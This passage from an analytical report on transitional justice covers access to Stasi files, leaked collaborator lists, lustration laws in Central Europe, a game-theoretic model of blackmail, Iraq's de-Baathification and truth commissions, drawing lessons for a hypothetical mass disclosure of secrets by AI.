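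These numbers would have overwhelmed any archive that had to release everything at once, but the German archive could let people queue. Even now, an applicant may wait up to 15 months to see a file, down from 18 a few years ago. The archive can find nothing on about 40% of applicants, and staff can identify the person behind only about 64% of the code names that people ask about. *SED-Opferbeauftragte fordert leichteren Zugang zu Stasi-Unterlagen* (2026) reports that Evelyn Zupke, the federal commissioner for victims of the East German regime, was still calling for easier access in November 2026.

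Before the opening, Gauck told the weekly *Die Zeit* that it would split society, and he did not rule out violence. No wave of revenge attacks is known to have followed, though nobody appears to have counted reprisals systematically. Some people were harmed in other ways. Gerhard Riege, a member of parliament, killed himself in February 1992 after his contacts with the Stasi in the 1950s became public. Vera Wollenberger, a dissident who had also entered parliament, discovered that her husband had informed on her, and divorced him.

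The files also cleared people of false accusations. To isolate some dissidents, the Stasi had spread rumours that they were informers. Lutz Rathenow, a writer and former dissident, told DW that without access to the files, such rumours would have destroyed many lives. The archive still gives priority to people who need their files to refute an accusation of collaboration.

### People who chose not to read

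Most people who suspected that the Stasi had a file on them never asked to see it. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) reports a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of these, 42% thought a file on them might exist, 15% were sure that none did, and the others didn't know. Only 28% of those who thought there might be a file had applied to read it.

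Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimate from this survey that about 5.25 million people suspected there was a file on them. By the end of 2020, about 2.17 million people had applied to see their files. The archive's total of 3.5 million requests is higher because it includes repeat and follow-up requests. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that most people who suspected there was a file on them did not apply to read it.

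To find out why, the researchers used newspaper and radio interviews to recruit people who believed they had a file but had not applied for it. They showed 134 of them a list of 15 possible reasons, and each person could choose more than one.

| Reason for not reading the file | Share of the 134 who chose it |
|---|---|
| The information is no longer relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague might have been an informer | 58.2% |
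| A friend or relative might have been an informer | 54.5% |
| It might damage their ability to trust | 44.0% |
| Bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| They expected nothing new | 38.8% |
| It is wrong to see East Germany only in terms of the Stasi | 38.1% |
| They might doubt their own judgement of character | 30.6% |
| The information is not accurate | 29.1% |
| They wanted to avoid difficult decisions | 27.6% |
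| Others regretted reading their files | 22.4% |
| They identified as staunch East German citizens | 21.6% |
| Others had not read their files | 14.9% |
| It would bring back memories of oppression | 14.2% |
| It would bring back memories of their own shameful behaviour | 8.2% |

The most common reason people gave for not reading their file was that it was irrelevant, but this was also the least informative reason. Of the 105 people who gave it, only one gave no other reason, and 73 also feared that someone close to them or a colleague had informed. Long interviews with another 22 non-readers explain how people could call the file irrelevant and still fear what was in it. One man used the words "relevant" or "relevance" 21 times, meaning that the file couldn't change the past, but he also said that knowing who had informed could haunt a person for life and destroy friendships. Another man,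 who suspected his former partner, had filled in the application more than once without sending it. He blamed the paperwork, then added that he didn't want to read who had betrayed him.

Several interviewees were protecting a particular relationship. One woman suspected her sister, and another the father of her younger daughter. None of them considered that the file might prove the suspicion wrong, as files sometimes did for people who read theirs. Others refused for political reasons. One loyal East German objected to having to ask the reunified state for permission to see his own file. Former members of the ruling party were much more likely than others to give loyalty to East Germany as a reason (43% against 11%), but about as likely to worry about colleagues.

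None of the interviewees mentioned punishment, accountability or apology. This doesn't show that East Germans in general were indifferent to justice, because the 134 and the 22 were volunteers, and none of the 22 reported severe persecution such as imprisonment or physical abuse. Hertwig and Ellerbrock suspect that people who had suffered such abuse felt more need to know who was responsible. People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, as the case of the man with the unsent form shows.

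Still, the German rules served a large group of people in the survey by letting them do nothing. A public database would take away that choice. The woman who suspected her sister could refuse to look up the name, but she couldn't stop a cousin from looking it up and telling her. The German rules also let people change their minds, as one interviewee was considering at 80, but people who learn something from a public database can't choose to forget it.

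### What an entry in the files proves

Secret-police files are often accurate about who met whom and when, because officers needed these details for their work. They are less reliable about what an informer said or meant. Officers wanted to show their superiors that they had recruited useful people, and informers were under pressure to deliver something. One of Hertwig and Ellerbrock's interviewees thought informers had probably invented reports for this reason, and remarked that the files were not "holy scriptures". A loyal East German with no sympathy for the archive believed officers had written alarmist reports to justify the surveillance.

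The files are also incomplete. The Stasi regularly removed and destroyed records under its own guidelines, and in 1989 and 1990 its officers tore up many more. Archive staff have pieced together about 1.73 million sheets by hand from about 600 containers, mostly sacks, and more than 15,000 containers remain. A contract to reconstruct torn records by computer ended in 2023 because the system could not process the quantity. If one informer's file was destroyed and another's survived, only the second informer can be exposed, regardless of what either of them did.

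With a complete file, a careful reader can often overcome these problems. A signed agreement, reports in the informer's handwriting and receipts for payment are hard to explain away, particularly if the same events appear in the victim's file. An index card contains much less information. The Stasi split its central index in two to limit what its own staff could learn. The F 16 index listed people by their real names but usually did not show what kind of file each person had. The F 22 index recorded the kind of file but not the name. Someone who obtained only the F 16 would have millions of names and usually no way to tell informers from the people they had spied on.

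An index is also much easier to copy than the files it describes. The lists that became public in Czechoslovakia, Poland and Latvia all came from registers or indexes, without the files that would have explained the entries.

### Lists that became public

In June 1992, Petr Cibulka, a former Czech dissident, published lists of alleged collaborators of the Czechoslovak secret police in his newspaper. They contained well over 100,000 names, usually with dates of birth and code names. Readers treated everyone on the lists as an informer, though some were people whom the secret police had only considered recruiting and who might never have known about it.

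The people named had no chance to respond before publication. Afterwards they could sue the interior ministry to clear their names, and many won, but a court judgment reached far fewer people than the newspaper had. Zdena Salivarová, a writer who had emigrated to Canada and published banned Czech books there, was on the list. She sued the ministry and won, and she also published a collection of letters from others on the list. In 2003 the ministry issued its own, much shorter list of about 75,000 collaborators. By then, Cibulka's version had been circulating for over ten years.

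Suing was also difficult, because the claimant often had to prove that a secret policeman had made a mistake. In 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovakia in such a case. Slovak courts had required a man registered as a collaborator to show that his registration broke the secret police's rules, even though those rules were secret.

By 2005, Poland had a stricter archive, held by the Institute of National Remembrance. That year, the journalist Bronisław Wildstein copied an index from its reading room and passed it to other journalists, and somebody put it online. The index had about 160,000 entries, each with little more than a name and a file number. It mixed secret-police officers and informers with people the police had only considered recruiting as informers. Because it gave no dates of birth, it also cast suspicion on the many people who shared a name with someone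 listed.

Wildstein lost his job at the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*. Parliament soon gave people the right to ask the institute whether they were the person in the index, and the institute had to answer within 14 days. This helped people who merely shared a name with someone in the index, but a "yes" did not show whether the applicant had informed. The affair increased pressure for broader vetting, and parliament passed a sweeping new law in 2006. The Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of it the following year.

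In December 2018 Latvia's National Archives published the card index that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had left in Riga. It listed more than 4,000 people as agents. Latvians called the index the "cheka bags", after the sacks it had been stored in. The cards gave code names and recruitment details but rarely showed what an agent had done, because most of the agents' files had gone to Russia. Some Latvians suspected that the KGB had left the cards behind to cause trouble.

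Politicians had argued for more than 25 years about whether to publish, and by the time they did, many of the people named were old or dead. Those still alive could ask for an official investigation and a court ruling, but without the files the courts often found no proof of deliberate collaboration. The release caused plenty of argument but no upheaval, and the president of the Supreme Court, who was named on one of the cards, denied having collaborated and stayed in office until 2020.

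Bulgaria also chose to publish names, but only those of people in certain positions. Under a 2006 law, the Dossier Commission checks everyone who has held specified public posts since 1989, as well as people in fields such as banking and the media. If it finds evidence that they worked for the communist secret services, it publishes their names. It has named a sitting president, dozens of ambassadors and, in 2012, 11 of the 15 metropolitans (senior bishops) of the Bulgarian Orthodox Church.

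The Bulgarian commission's decisions are more reliable than a leaked index, because its staff examine the surviving records and the people it names can appeal to the administrative courts. But officials destroyed a large part of the files in 1990, so the commission can name someone on the basis of a card or register entry even if the file that might have excused them no longer exists. The law requires exposure but not dismissal, which has helped it survive challenges. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a lawyer whom the commission had exposed, partly because the exposure had no legal consequences for him.

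### Syria after December 2024

Syria lost some of its files because nobody took custody of them when the regime fell. After rebels captured Damascus on 8 December 2024, families searching for missing relatives entered prisons and intelligence offices, as did fighters, looters and journalists. People trampled on the papers, burned some and carried others away. Human rights organisations urged the new authorities to guard the buildings, because the documents could show what had happened to tens of thousands of prisoners. Journalists later obtained and reported on more than 100,000 of the regime's records. The new government set up commissions on transitional justice and missing persons in May 2025, but by then nobody knew how many records had been lost.

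Revenge killings also followed the fall of the regime, and some of the victims were people whom neighbours accused of informing. There is no good evidence of how often a document from the scattered files, rather than a reputation, led to a killing. People in a small town often think they know who the informers are without seeing a file. The country was also emerging from nearly 14 years of civil war and was full of armed men. The losses to the archives are well established, but the killings in Syria do not show that open files cause violence.

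### Does exposure damage trust?

In *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust*, the political scientist Cynthia Horne finds that trust in politics generally rose more in post-communist countries where lustration was more extensive. Supporters of disclosure after 1989 had expected it to restore trust in the state, but the rise was slower and smaller than reformers had hoped. The effect on trust between people was unclear, and some studies found little or no change, although opponents had feared that disclosure would damage relations between neighbours.

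Horne's summary gives no effect sizes, and the selection problem applies here too, since more capable governments may be better at both lustration and earning trust. Trust may also have risen mainly because lustration often removed compromised officials, rather than because of what people learned about informers. A government that exposed its officials but left them in place might not see the same rise.

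Horne thinks reformers misjudged how people would react. They expected the public to be shocked and informers to be ashamed. But people had informed for many reasons, including fear for their families, and those who found out about the informing reacted with anything from anger to sympathy. Many former informers stayed in public life, and voters kept electing some of them.

The effect on trust between people is unclear, but that offers little reassurance about a disclosure by AI. Surveys usually measure such trust by asking whether most people can be trusted, and a woman whose husband informed on her may lose her marriage without changing her answer. In Germany, the people who most feared what they would learn could also leave their files unread. Of the 134 non-readers, 44% said one reason was that reading their file might damage their ability to trust. If they were right, voluntary access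 prevented some of the damage, and a release to everyone could do more harm than the surveys found.

### Controlled and uncontrolled access

Controlling access to the files seems to have made less difference to public order than people feared in 1992. The lists published in Czechoslovakia, Poland and Latvia caused no known wave of violence either. Germany also had money, experienced West German judges and an old elite that had lost power, so its calm was not necessarily due to the Stasi Records Act. Control made a clearer difference to people who had done nothing wrong. Germany normally kept victims' names out of other people's copies, whereas in Poland people whom the secret police had merely considered recruiting were listed on a website beside real informers.

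Much of this protection came from examining the file before making a name public. Germany and Bulgaria both did this, although Bulgaria published the results. Germany also waited for a request before examining a file, which spread the work over decades and let people choose not to know what their files contained. A government could adopt either rule without the other. One with too few staff to check everyone could begin with people in high office, as Bulgaria did, and let everyone else apply for their own records.

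Both rules work only if the custodian has the only usable copy. The German Act could order newspapers to return original documents because the documents were few and on paper. Wildstein got around the Polish rules with a single visit to a reading room, and nobody could withdraw the list once it was online. If several companies or foreign agencies had the results of an AI search, a law modelled on the German one would bind only those within the jurisdiction of the country that passed it.

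AI would also weaken the protection of third parties, because language models can often identify people without their names, as Lermen and colleagues found with online posts. Even with names blacked out, an informer's report about a choir rehearsal in a small town in 1983 might contain enough detail for a model to work out who else was there.

AI could shorten victims' wait for their files by helping staff find them faster. The Bundesarchiv has scanned more than four million cards from the Stasi's central name index and is training neural networks to read the names, dates and places of birth on them. The networks have become much better at this, but the archive is still testing them on 30 different card layouts. Once the system works, the archive will also have a searchable list of several million people, mostly without any indication of who informed and who was spied on. It will have to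 make sure that nobody copies the list.

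## Lustration and purges: naming or removing compromised officials

Besides deciding who may read secret files, a country has to decide what to do with officials named in them. After 1989, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland each dealt differently with officials who had informed for the communist secret police. The Czechs dismissed them, the Hungarians exposed those who would not resign, and the Poles let them stay if they confessed.

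Before all three countries passed lustration laws, politicians there made accusations from unchecked files, which *Explaining Lustration in Eastern Europe* (Williams, Szczerbiak and Fowler, 2003) calls "wild lustration". In 1991 a Czechoslovak parliamentary commission named ten members of parliament as informers, though they denied it. In 1992 the Polish interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, denounced 64 members of parliament, many of them former dissidents, the day before a confidence vote that his government expected to lose. The government fell anyway, and the affair discredited lustration in Poland for years. In Hungary, Prime Minister József Antall gave the leaders of a smaller party in his coalition envelopes with information about their own files. The laws that followed gave such decisions to civil servants or judges.

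In a Czech poll in July 1991, 80% of respondents welcomed the prospect of a public sector without secret-police collaborators. Two-thirds also thought that the parties were using lustration to compete with one another.

### Dismissal, exposure and confession

The Czechoslovak parliament passed its law in October 1991 with the votes of 148 of its 300 members, and only because 70 others abstained. The law protected about 9,000 posts, including judges, prosecutors, senior civil servants, colonels, managers of state companies and heads of university departments. It barred former secret-police officers and informers from these posts, but also former members of the party militia and Communist Party officials from district level upwards. The roles of these last two groups had never been secret, so the law was both a lustration and a purge in the terms used here. Parliament made an exception for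 party officials who had served during the reforms of 1968.

The interior ministry looked each person up in the secret-police registers and issued a certificate. Anyone found to have collaborated was dismissed or demoted, regardless of mitigating circumstances. The law covered posts such as head of a chemistry department but exempted elected politicians, although every major party except the Communists demanded certificates from its own candidates.

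The registers included "candidates for collaboration", people whom the secret police had perhaps only watched or questioned, and the law at first treated them as suspects. By October 1992, an appeal commission had reviewed about 300 of their complaints and found conscious collaboration in only 13, according to the Czech chapter of *Justice as Prevention* (Mayer-Rieckh and de Greiff 2007). Innocent people were probably more likely to complain, so the error rate for the whole category may have been lower. Even so, being listed as a candidate was a terrible basis for taking away someone's job. The Constitutional Court struck out the category that year and upheld the rest of the law. Since then, people who dispute a certificate have had to complain to the ministry and, if that fails, sue it.

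The ministry issued 402,270 certificates between 1991 and 2001, and about 3% of them reported collaboration. Parliament had intended the law to last five years. It extended the law twice, overriding President Václav Havel's veto, and the second time it set no end date.

Hungary's 1994 law relied on the threat of publicity. Panels of three judges checked whether people in senior posts had worked with the domestic secret police, belonged to the wartime fascist party or served in the squads that helped to crush the 1956 revolution. They also checked whether officials had received secret-police reports as part of their jobs. If a panel found any of these, it told the official, who could resign and keep the finding secret or stay in office and have it published. Officials could challenge a finding in court before it was published.

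By early December 2003 the panels had vetted 7,872 people and found incriminating data on 126. Twenty-four of them resigned. The panels closed 14 cases because the person's term of office had ended, and 42 because the evidence was too weak. They published only 15 decisions, and the other 31 cases were still open. Ten of the 15 people named had merely received reports, so after nine years the process had publicly identified five agents.

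The judges required two pieces of evidence before they published, but the security services decided which files to hand over. Parliament kept changing the list of posts, from 10,000–12,000 in 1994 down to at most 1,000 in 1996, when the former communists governed, and back up to 7,000–8,000 in 2000. The law also covered only one branch of the old security services, because the politicians who first drafted it had not known there were others. In June 2002 it emerged that the serving prime minister, Péter Medgyessy, had been a secret officer in counter-intelligence, one of the branches the law did not cover. He remained in office until 2004.

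The Polish law of 1997 required about 20,000 people, including ministers, members of parliament, judges and all barristers, to state in writing whether they had worked for the secret services. Those who admitted it could keep their jobs. A special prosecutor compared the statements with the archives and took suspected liars before a division of the appeal court. Anyone the court found to have lied lost their post and could not hold another for ten years. The accused got a trial, which the Czechs did not offer at first, but it was not always fair. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Polish politician who had been allowed to read the secret evidence against him only in a closed registry and could not take his notes away.

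David (2013), in *Transitional Justice and Changing Memories of the Past in Central Europe*, argues that each law also sent the public a message about how bad informing had been. Dismissal presents it as a grave wrong for which the informer is fully responsible. Exposure without dismissal suggests that the system was mostly to blame, and a confession lets a responsible person show that they have changed. When people in the three countries heard the same story about an informer, the Czechs judged him much more harshly, averaging 2.7 on an animosity scale from −8 to 8, compared with 0.5 for the Poles and 0.3 for the Hungarians. David concludes that the current law shapes how people see the old wrongdoing. But the Czechs may have passed the harshest law because they already held the harshest views, and a survey taken 16 years later is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

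### An informer in the ministry

The story came from an experiment that David (2011) describes in *Lustration and Transitional Justice*. In May and June 2007, survey agencies interviewed representative samples of 1,013 Czechs, 1,033 Hungarians and 1,004 Poles. Every respondent heard about a Mr Novak (Nowak in Poland, Kovács in Hungary), who had secretly reported on his colleagues under communism and had recently taken a job at a government ministry.

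Only the ending varied. The ministry either dismissed Novak or kept him. Details of his past, including his code name, either became public or did not. Novak either confessed or denied everything. A confession may count for less once the facts are public, so David also varied whether the exposure or the confession came first. These four choices made 16 versions, and each person heard one at random.

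Respondents then said whether they trusted the ministry and whether they expected it to work efficiently, obey the law and be loyal to democracy. David added up their answers to get a score from 0 to 16, which averaged about 7. The table shows how many points each ending added compared with its opposite.

| Ending | All three countries | Czech Republic | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, not kept on | +2.87 | +3.83 | +3.02 | +1.81 |
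| Confessed, did not deny | +0.95 | +1.17 | +1.05 | +0.57 (not significant) |
| Exposed, not left unexposed | +0.29 (not significant) | +0.64 (not significant) | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |

Dismissal raised trust in the government most everywhere, including in Hungary, where the law never required it. Its effect was about six-tenths of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of one sentence in a story. Confession helped about a third as much. If the effects add up, a ministry that kept a repentant Novak would score about 6.2, and one that dismissed a Novak who denied everything would score about 8.1. Giving officials a second chance may have other merits, but it was clearly less effective than dismissal at earning trust for the government.

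Choi and David (2012), in *Lustration systems and trust*, report that exposure lowered people's trust in the official, Novak, while dismissal and confession raised it. Exposure had no detectable effect on trust in the government. Perhaps people trusted Novak more after his dismissal because they felt he had been punished for what he did.

All the respondents heard at the start of the story what Novak had done, so the experiment could test only whether it mattered that the details also became public, not how people react when they first learn that an official was an informer. This is a weakness for most purposes, but it makes the result more relevant to a disclosure shock, where everyone would already know and the government would have to decide what to do next. In that position, David's respondents cared much more about whether Novak kept his job than about whether anyone published his code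 name.

In Poland, a confession did more good if the official had not already been exposed. David suggests that Poles, who are mostly Catholic and had a law built on confession, were stricter about what counted as a real confession. If that is right, a sudden disclosure would undermine most confessions, because officials would be exposed before they could confess.

These numbers have limitations. Only 26% of the Poles the agency approached took part. Between 17% and 21% of respondents gave the wrong answer when asked what had happened to Novak, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the true ones. David also warns that average effects can differ from the effects within particular groups. A survey in Iraq, he writes, might find that dismissing Saddam Hussein's loyalists raised trust only among the Shia majority. In Central Europe, dismissal still had a strong effect after David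 allowed for how harshly people judged the informer. But the story covered only one official in one ministry, and it did not suggest that his replacement might be just as bad.

### The blackmail argument

Supporters of lustration in all three countries also said that former informers in high office were open to blackmail. Officers had stolen or destroyed thousands of files in 1989, and nobody knew who had copies. Williams and colleagues point out that the politicians who made this argument offered no hard evidence for it. The lack of evidence is not surprising, because both parties to successful blackmail have good reason to keep quiet.

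A Polish case shows what they feared. In 2016 the widow of Czesław Kiszczak, a former head of the communist security apparatus, turned out to have a file that recorded Lech Wałęsa as an informer between 1970 and 1976. Wałęsa, who later led the Solidarity movement and was president from 1990 to 1995, has denied collaborating. Nobody has shown that Kiszczak used the file against him, but he could have, and no Polish law at the time would have made it public.

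Ang and Nalepa, in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, model this fear as a game between an elected politician and a former secret-police officer. The officer holds evidence against the politician with probability π. The officer knows whether the evidence exists, but the politician knows only π. The officer then either demands a change of policy or stays silent. If the officer makes a demand, the politician decides how much of it to grant, from none to all. An officer who has evidence can then publish it.

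Policy is a point on a line. The politician and the voters want 0, and the officer wants some larger number *a*. Each player loses the square of the distance between the final policy and the one they prefer, so the politician loses *x*² by conceding *x*. Exposure, which might end the politician's career, makes them lose a further *F*. An officer who bluffs by making a demand without evidence loses *c*. Ang and Nalepa treat tougher lustration as a lower π, because a secret the state has already published is no use to a blackmailer.

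In a simplified case, officers lose little by bluffing, so every officer makes a demand and the demand reveals nothing about whether the evidence exists. A politician who refuses suffers *F* with probability π, an average loss of π*F*. A politician who concedes *x* loses *x*². Conceding is therefore worthwhile only if *x*² is at most π*F*, so the most that the officer can extract is √(π*F*). The table gives this largest concession for two values of *F*, assuming that the officer wants at least that much.

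| Chance that the officer has evidence (π) | Largest concession if *F* = 4 | Largest concession if *F* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.49 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Lustration lowers the chance of evidence, but the concession falls by a smaller proportion. With *F* = 4, cutting that chance ninefold, from 0.81 to 0.09, cuts the concession only threefold, from 1.8 to 0.6. A half-finished lustration could therefore leave blackmailers with considerable influence.

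The columns show that the more the public punishes exposed politicians, the more a politician will give up to avoid exposure. Raising *F* from 4 to 9 increases every concession by half. A country that treats an old lapse as unforgivable therefore gives more power to whoever holds proof of it. If David is right that harsh laws make people judge informers more harshly, a dismissal law that misses many of the files could make the remaining ones more valuable.

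The result changes if bluffing carries a high penalty, for example because journalists check such claims and expose false ones. Only officers with evidence then make demands, so the politician knows that the threat is real and gives up more (√*F*, or 2 in the example). But the politician makes this concession only when evidence exists, so at π = 0.09 the average concession falls to 0.18, against 0.6 when everyone bluffs. If the penalty is moderate, officers without evidence bluff some of the time. A bluff can work even on innocent politicians, because secret-police officers invented reports and an innocent person cannot be sure what is in the files. Ang and Nalepa expect the penalty for bluffing to be lower where fake news survives for longer. Cheap AI forgeries would also lower it.

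The paper's abstract and main text contradict each other on whether blackmail gets worse when the officer and the politician are further apart politically. The effect also disappears under a slightly different assumption about preferences.

### What the cross-national data add

Ang and Nalepa could not observe blackmail directly, but they reasoned that a party should be less united around its programme if some of its members give in to blackmailers. They compared expert ratings of the unity and programmes of about 310 parties with a score for each country's lustration. The score counts steps towards lustration, such as passing a law, as a share of all steps for and against it. Parties in the country with the highest score rated 0.17 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than parties in countries that had not attempted lustration.

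This fits the model, but many other things also unite parties. The paper's statistical method probably doesn't deal with the selection problem, although the paper argues that it does. Each country has only one lustration score, so the data can't separate lustration from whatever else is distinctive about the country. Two other predictions had weaker support. Press freedom, which should make bluffing harder, had only a weakly significant effect. The number of years since the transition, which should make voters care less about old secrets, had no significant effect.

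Nalepa's later book, *After Authoritarianism* (Nalepa 2022), distinguishes measures that uncover secrets, namely truth commissions and lustration, from purges. To compare them, Nalepa built a worldwide dataset of laws and other events and looked at what happened to political corruption and the power of former elites.

Truth commissions had the best results. According to Horne's (2023) review of the book, they were associated with markedly less corruption and weaker old elites. Lustration had good, neutral or even bad effects depending on the statistical model. Bronnikov's (2024) review adds that lustration seems to work much better above a certain threshold, where it both exposes hidden collaborators and keeps leaders of the old regime out of politics and administration. That is at least consistent with the blackmail model, in which a few remaining secrets still do damage.

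The book's two reviewers disagree about purges. Bronnikov reports that purges improved democracy, and that removing the old leadership did more to redistribute power than thoroughly purging the ranks. Horne reports that purges can harm democracy by stripping the state of trained people, but is inconsistent about where this happens, first naming states that were already weak and later states with a lot of capacity. These reviews are not enough to conclude that the book settles the matter.

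Horne's more fundamental objection is that the dataset records a measure when parliament passes a law, although governments often never apply such laws. It lists Bulgaria as having purged its leadership because of a law that mostly affected academics. Bulgaria's Dossier Commission, however, has named thousands of former collaborators without any formal lustration law. If Bulgarian democracy improved, it is hard to say whether the law or the commission's disclosures were responsible. Bronnikov shares the concern about laws that are never applied.

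Horne also thinks that real laws do not separate secret from public roles. The Czech law covered both informers and well-known party officials, and the laws of Romania, Bulgaria and Lithuania also mixed the two. The definition of a purge affects the practical advice. Nalepa defines a purge as the removal of people whose roles were known, attributes its harm to the loss of skilled people, and concludes that new democracies should learn to use the skills of the old regime's staff. Horne would define a purge as a removal that is arbitrary and political. Under that definition, the harm may come from breaking the rule of law, and removing skilled people after fair hearings might do much less damage.

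### Losing people who know the job

Iraq is the usual cautionary example of a purge. On 16 May 2003, soon after the fall of Saddam Hussein, the American-led occupation authority began de-Baathification, the removal of the ruling Baath Party from public life. It banned members of the party's four senior ranks from public employment. It also removed full members of any rank from the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals.

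The policy dismissed people by rank, with almost no regard for their conduct. Many teachers, doctors and engineers had joined the party because their careers largely depended on it. They lost their jobs along with the regime's enforcers, often leaving nobody in their offices who knew how to run a power station or a payroll. Estimates of the number dismissed range from about 20,000 to more than 100,000. Within a year the authority was trying to reinstate thousands of teachers.

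A week after the first order, the authority dissolved the army and other security forces, which left several hundred thousand people with military training and no income. Some of them joined the insurgency. Iraq is a poor test of de-Baathification itself because the invasion, the looting of government buildings and the end of the army all happened within a couple of months. Nobody can say how much of the later violence Iraq would have avoided by keeping its school heads. The damage to public services is easier to attribute to de-Baathification. Ang and Nalepa also mention that it kept candidates, most of them Sunni, off the ballot and inflamed ethnic tensions.

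A government can judge each official separately instead of keeping or firing everyone. In *Purging the Police in Nascent Democracies*, Nalepa and Piotrowska (2024) argue that new democracies usually keep the police force they inherit if its members are competent and loyal, and disband it if they are incompetent or devoted to the old regime. Case-by-case checks are most likely when the force falls between these extremes. Poland checked its prosecutors this way after 1989, when commissions examined individual service records. The commissions removed 10% of prosecutors and a third of the staff of the general prosecutor's office, with little fuss and long before Poland had a lustration law.

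However, individual checks take time and need checkers whom people trust. Governments also do not always choose what works. According to Nalepa and Piotrowska, a new government that knows little about its police may disband a competent force.

### When everyone has the secrets

Blackmail depends on the threat of revealing a secret, so it fails once the secret is public. If an AI released everything to everyone, politicians would suffer the consequences of exposure at once, but nobody could later blackmail them with the same material. In this one respect, total disclosure would have the same effect as a perfect lustration, without the courts, the appeals or the option to resign quietly.

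The situation is more dangerous when only a few organisations have the results. Someone who had read every official's old messages would rarely need to bluff. In the simplified model, π would then be close to 1 for every official with something to hide, and with *F* = 4 each would concede up to 2. The results would not be safe with governments either. Antall's envelopes went to his own coalition partners, and he had only paper files on a limited number of people.

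Blackmail becomes less effective as more people obtain copies of the evidence. Ang and Nalepa's model has only one officer but is simple to extend. Suppose that evidence exists with probability π, and that someone else will publish it with probability *q* even if the politician concedes. Conceding then saves only π(1 − *q*)*F*, so the largest concession the politician would make is √(π(1 − *q*)*F*). With *F* = 4 and π = 0.81, it falls from 1.8 to 0.9 if *q* rises from 0 to 0.75. A politician who is sure that the secret will come out has no reason to concede anything. This suggests that blackmail would work best in the weeks or months when a few people have the data and nobody yet expects a general release.

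Even after secrets become public, a government still has to decide who keeps their job. The Central European examples are of limited help here because they involved few guilty people. About 3% of Czech certificates reported collaboration, and Hungarian panels found incriminating data on 1.6% of the people they vetted. A ministry with 1,000 staff can replace 30 people without much trouble. If AI found serious wrongdoing by 400 of the 1,000, a strict dismissal rule would do to that ministry roughly what de-Baathification did to Iraq's ministries, and many of the replacements would have similar records.

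A government in that position could limit dismissals to grave wrongs or to the most powerful posts. Bronnikov's account of the leadership purges offers some support for starting at the top. But the rule would have to look fair, and David's experiment does not show how people would react to a ministry that dismissed one compromised official like Novak and kept 399 others. People might become more forgiving once they learned how common the wrongdoing was, or they might equally decide that the whole state was rotten.

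Research on corruption gives some grounds for the second fear. Shortly before Mexico's 2021 congressional elections, Rivera, Seira and Jha (2026), in *Apex Corruption Erodes Democratic Values*, recruited more than 3,300 people in the state of Oaxaca and showed some of them three minutes of real footage of senior politicians exchanging stacks of cash. According to official records, turnout was 4 to 6 percentage points lower among those who had watched than among those who had not, and almost 16 points lower among those who had watched only a week before the vote. Turnout fell most, by 22 points, when the footage implicated the ruling party, which had campaigned against corruption. Viewers also became less willing to volunteer as election observers, and their support for democracy remained lower four months later.

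Bad news about the government does not alone explain the damage, since a video about Mexico's poor economic performance made people more likely to vote. Rivera and colleagues also compared people in 17 Latin American countries who happened to answer a survey just before or just after a scandal broke. Support for democracy fell slightly after scandals about top politicians, but scandals about lower officials had little or no effect.

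That last finding helps reconcile the Mexican results with David's, in which publishing an ordinary ministry employee's past did not harm the government. People seem to accept that some officials are crooked as long as they still believe in their leaders. An AI disclosure would probably implicate both officials and leaders at once. Neither experiment tested whether removing compromised leaders quickly would limit the loss of faith in democracy, but the strong effect of dismissal in David's experiment makes that a reasonable guess.

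## Truth commissions and the effects of testimony on victims

Victims have little part in lustration and purges, which deal with officials, but truth commissions rely on victims' testimony for much of their evidence. Studies of commissions now suggest that public truth-telling often makes victims feel worse, even where it improves relations between neighbours. Supporters of commissions had long assumed that testifying would help victims heal.

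### How a commission works

A government usually creates a commission by law or decree, although El Salvador's came out of peace talks run by the UN. The mandate sets the period and wrongs the commission will investigate, its powers, its deadline and who counts as a victim. Chile's first commission, created in 1990, could examine only deaths and disappearances, so torture survivors had to wait for another commission in 2003. Governments now also use such tools without a political transition, as the Auschwitz Institute (2020) points out.

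Staff then take statements from victims and relatives, mostly in private. South Africa's commission took about 21,000 statements and invited roughly one in ten of those who gave them to speak at a public hearing. Staff usually record the victim, place, date and type of abuse in a database, which can reveal patterns, such as the same army unit appearing in many killings.

Investigators check testimony against court files, hospital and morgue records, press reports and the archives of human rights groups. El Salvador's commission refused to base a finding on a single witness, and it graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. No commission can investigate thousands of cases this thoroughly. The Salvadoran commission received about 22,000 complaints, examined around 30 illustrative cases in depth and described the rest mostly through statistics.

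South Africa's truth commission broadcast its hearings, while the Chilean and Salvadoran commissions worked behind closed doors, partly to protect witnesses. Public accusations raise the question of what commissions owe the accused. In 1997 a South African appeal court ruled that the commission had to warn people before it heard evidence that would damage them. The following year F. W. de Klerk, the last president of the apartheid era, went to court over a passage about him in the commission's report, and the commission blacked out the passage so that it could publish on time.

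A commission's final report sets out findings and recommendations, which governments are often free to ignore. A review by Onur Bakiner, summarised by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, found that commissions had modest effects on government policy and prosecutions, mainly where victims' and human rights groups kept up the pressure.

Truth commissions usually start with witnesses and then look for documents. After an AI disclosure, a commission would have the documents, and probably the accusations, before anyone had testified. It could still corroborate each record, grade its evidence and hear the accused, but only in a small fraction of cases. South Africa's commission needed more than two years to deal with 21,000 statements, and a disclosure could produce half a million suspects. A commission could reliably describe what had happened overall, but most individual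 accusations would remain unchecked.

### Naming the perpetrators

Chile's commission did not publish the names of perpetrators. Half of its eight members had supported the former military government and half had opposed it, and its founding decree barred it from ruling on anyone's guilt. Its report, delivered in February 1991, confirmed that 2,279 people had died or disappeared. The report named the victims and often the organisation responsible, and the commission sent evidence of crimes to the courts. President Patricio Aylwin apologised to the victims' families on television on behalf of the state, and Congress approved pensions for them the next year. The army, which the former dictator Augusto Pinochet still commanded, rejected the report.

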